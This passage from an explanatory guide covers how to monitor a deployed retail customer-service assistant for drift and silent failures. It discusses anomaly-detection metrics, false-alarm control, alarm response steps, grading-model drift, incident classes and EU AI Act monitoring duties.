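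Researchers have proposed several other replacements, and Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random scores can beat them too. The main test used 250 series with one known anomaly each. Random scores "passed" on a series if they reached 90% of the result of the best of six real detectors. With a single random attempt, they passed on at most 11% of series under any of the new metrics. When Lyu kept the best of 41 attempts, the metrics differed sharply:

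| Metric | One attempt | Best of 41 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards flags close to the anomaly | 11% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC, based on hit rates and false-alarm rates | 4% | 60% |
| VUS-PR, based on precision and recall | 2% | 8% |

Lucky guesses rarely produce high precision when anomalies are rare, because random flags are seldom right. In the typical series, only 0.34% of points were anomalous. The six real detectors were fairly simple, and stronger ones would have been harder for random guessing to match. Lyu recommends reporting single runs, or at least the number of attempts, and preferring metrics based on precision.

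The assistant's operator could make the same mistake by trying 41 combinations of settings on the 20 test weeks and reporting the best. It is safer to choose the settings on ten of those weeks and report the results from the other ten. For a live monitor, the clearest measures are the delay in detecting each planted fault and the number of false alarms per month. The random detector finds the fault after 20 hours on average but raises more than one false alarm a day.

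### Forty series at once

Suppose the operator monitors ten measures in each of four slices. If 2% of normal hours fall outside each envelope, the 40 series produce 40 × 24 × 2%, or about 19, false alarms a day. If two real changes occur each month, more than 99% of the alarms are false.

The table compares several remedies for false alarms across 40 independent series that behave like the refusal count. Without a remedy, these series produce 16 false alarms a day, because the counts take only whole numbers.

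| Rule | False alarms in all 40 series | Average delay for a rise from 2% to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Any hour outside 4 to 18 | 16 a day | 6 hours |
| Any hour outside 1 to 23 | About 1 a week | 56 hours |
| Two hours in a row above 18, or two below 4 | About 1 a week | 38 hours |
| Three hours in a row above 18, or three below 4 | About 1 in two years | 9 days |
| CUSUM for rises and falls | 1 every five days | 7 hours |
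| False discovery rate of 10%, in a quiet period | 1 in ten weeks | Over 7 days |

Requiring two high hours in a row before raising an alarm detects problems faster than widening the limits, but it misses any burst that lasts only one hour. Its false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the hours being independent. If one high hour makes the next ten times as likely to be high, false alarms become ten times as frequent.

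The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of alarms that are false. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) describes methods that control this rate as data arrive. Each test has a threshold, the accepted chance of a false alarm on that test. With a target of 10%, the sum of all thresholds so far must not exceed 10% of the number of alarms (or 10%, if there has been no alarm). More alarms therefore allow higher thresholds for later tests. But if there are no alarms for months, the thresholds shrink towards zero and the method can no longer detect anything, a problem known as *alpha-death*.

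Rebjock and colleagues avoid it by gradually forgetting old tests and alarms. If each step multiplies their weight by δ, a constant threshold of

α · η · (1 − δ)

meets their condition even when no alarm ever occurs. Here α is the target and η is a smoothing constant. With α = 10%, η = 1 and a memory of about one week, or 6,720 tests, the threshold is 0.0015%. An hour then needs at least 26 refusals to raise an alarm, which explains the long delay in the table. After an alarm, the budget grows and the limits become less strict.

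All the rules that test single hours are slow for a small, lasting change. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review methods that add up evidence instead. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

ln(average run length)/I,

where I measures how much evidence one observation provides. For a rise from 2% to 3%, an hour of the assistant's traffic gives I = 1.1. Suppose the operator wants all 40 CUSUMs together to raise no more false alarms than one does now. Each then needs a run length 40 times as long, which adds only ln(40)/1.1, or a little over three hours, to the delay. Raising the CUSUM thresholds is therefore the best first step for the assistant, with wide single-hour limits for sudden bursts.

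Controlling the false discovery rate is harder for lasting changes. Halme and Koivunen explain that the strictest version limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm if nothing changes. Known methods do this by raising their thresholds over time, so they are slow to detect late changes. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) proposes a looser criterion, error over patience, which allows more errors the longer the monitoring lasts.

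Real series aren't independent of each other, so one cause can set off several alarms. Staff can treat alarms that start within the same few hours as one incident.

### What to do when an alarm goes off

For most alarms, the operator should start with the quickest checks:

1. **Check the logging.** Look for missing records, duplicate records, test traffic without its mark, and a new version of the classifier.
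2. **Locate the slice.** Break the change down by customer, model version, system prompt, language and task. A rise that comes from one customer needs a different response from one that affects everyone.
3. **Send probes**, both directly to the model and through the whole assistant.
4. **Read a sample of outputs** if privacy rules and contracts permit it.
5. **Decide.** Repair the fault, return to an earlier version, approve a new baseline, or keep watching until a set date.
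6. **Record** the outcome in the same log as the baseline resets.

If there is a possible leak of account details, however, the operator should restrict the assistant or pass the affected conversations to staff before investigating.

The first step is harder when another language model grades the answers. A fall in the grades may mean that the assistant got worse or that the grading model was updated by its supplier. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these two causes with *anchors*, a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. The current grading model grades the anchors repeatedly. Since the anchors never change, a shift in their grades must come from the grading model.

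In Li's experiments, this method correctly identified the grading model as the cause in all 60 runs with an unannounced version change and in 110 of 120 runs with stricter grading instructions. A common alternative, repeating a standard test at the 5% level after every new observation, raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. However, if the assistant's grades and the anchors trigger alarms at about the same time, Li's rule attributes both to the grading model, so a real fault in the assistant that coincides with an update may go unnoticed at first.

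Li also shows why the second step matters. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one of them, but separate monitors for each topic did.

For the fourth step, even a small sample can help. If refusals have risen from 10 to 15 an hour, a third of the current refusals are new, and a random sample of ten has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. Some refusals were probably unjustified before the change too, so whoever reads the sample should judge a mix of refusals from before and after the change, without seeing the dates.

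Sometimes no one is allowed to read the conversations. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes ProxyDrift, a system for this case. It represents each request by values on a fixed list of dimensions, compares how often those values occur, and has a language model write artificial requests with similar properties. Staff could send these requests to the assistant and read the answers. This can expose a fault on a common topic, but it would miss a problem that depends on a detail outside the listed dimensions.

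A confirmed change also affects limits other than the one that set off the alarm. Xie points out that operators may have to suspend old calibration guarantees and rebuild them. If the phone launch has changed what customers ask, for instance, the operator should recheck the refusal classifier's expected error rate as well as the refusal baseline.

### Monitors that fail silently

Some faults never trigger an alarm. Suppose the retailer shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, but nobody updates the assistant's documents. The customers' questions, the assistant's answers and the share of refusals all stay the same, but every answer about the refund period is wrong. This is *concept drift*, a change in the relation between inputs and correct outcomes. Naveed and colleagues found only two sources on monitoring it, and they conclude that existing approaches are better at finding visible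 changes than at showing whether those changes do harm.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures of AI systems into six classes. It counts 19 of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert went off and someone found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. For each class, the table adds an example for the assistant and a suitable check.

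| Failure class | Silent public incidents | Example for the assistant | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model drift | 2 of 4 | The supplier changes the model without notice | Fixed probes |
| Infrastructure | 0 of 4 | Requests time out | Error rates, response times |
| Integration | 4 of 10 | The search returns an outdated refund page | Age of retrieved documents |
| Evaluation | 5 of 5 | The classifier overlooks a new style of refusal | Answers that people have labelled |
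| Safety and compliance | 8 of 13 | An answer contains another customer's address | Screening of every answer |
| Operational | No public cases | The alarm goes to someone who has left the company | Regular drills |

The classes are more useful than the percentages. Bajaj assigned the labels. The second reviewer agreed on the class of all 20 incidents in a sample, but doesn't appear to have judged whether they were silent. The collection also includes the British Post Office's Horizon software, an accounting system rather than AI. Like the companies' own incident reports, the collection probably leaves out many faults that monitoring caught quickly, so the true share of silent failures may be lower.

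The monitor can also break. If a faulty data pipeline keeps sending the last value it received, the refusal count might stay at 11 for days, well inside the envelope. The operator can catch this with an alarm for five identical hourly counts in a row, which occur by chance only about once a year. A separate alarm should go off if no data arrive.

Neither check tests whether a warning reaches anyone. About once a month, without telling the staff on duty, the operator can plant enough marked test refusals to set off the CUSUM and measure how long the staff take to respond. The test refusals must stay out of the baseline.

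### What EU law requires and leaves open

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must monitor them after release. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* summarises how Spain's AI supervisory agency interprets this duty. A provider needs automatic alerts, a way to collect and log indicators, and interfaces for the people who watch them. The agency recommends continuous monitoring and regular tests of performance and accuracy, and has a separate guide on reporting serious incidents.

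These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU laws, either as a safety component or as the product itself.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

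An assistant that only answers a retailer's customers probably falls outside these groups, but that could change if the retailer also used it to screen job applicants. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a company that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can take on the duties of a provider, which are much heavier than those of an ordinary business user.

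How well a monitor has to work is still largely undecided. Mondaq's summary of the Spanish guide lists types of indicators and alerts but no maximum detection delay or false-alarm rate. Technical standards may eventually be more specific, but in May 2026 Data Protection Report counted only three in public draft, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, and most of the others were still in preparation.

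Providers of the most capable general-purpose models face separate expectations. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (DG CNECT, 2026), from the European Commission's digital department, explains that the code requires them to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission had begun questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their own incidents.

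### How an outsider can judge a monitor

A business customer or an auditor doesn't need access to the source code to form a first opinion. The operator should be able to produce:

- a replay test on data that played no part in setting the thresholds, with detection delays for several sizes of change
- the number of alarms in the past three months across all series, and the share that had a real cause
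- the first approved baseline, the current one, and the reason for every reset in between
- evidence that people regularly check a sample of answers, including some from periods without an alarm
- a method for noticing when a classifier or grading model has changed
- the date of the last unannounced drill and the time staff took to respond
- a list of known faults that the monitor cannot detect, and the other safeguards against them.
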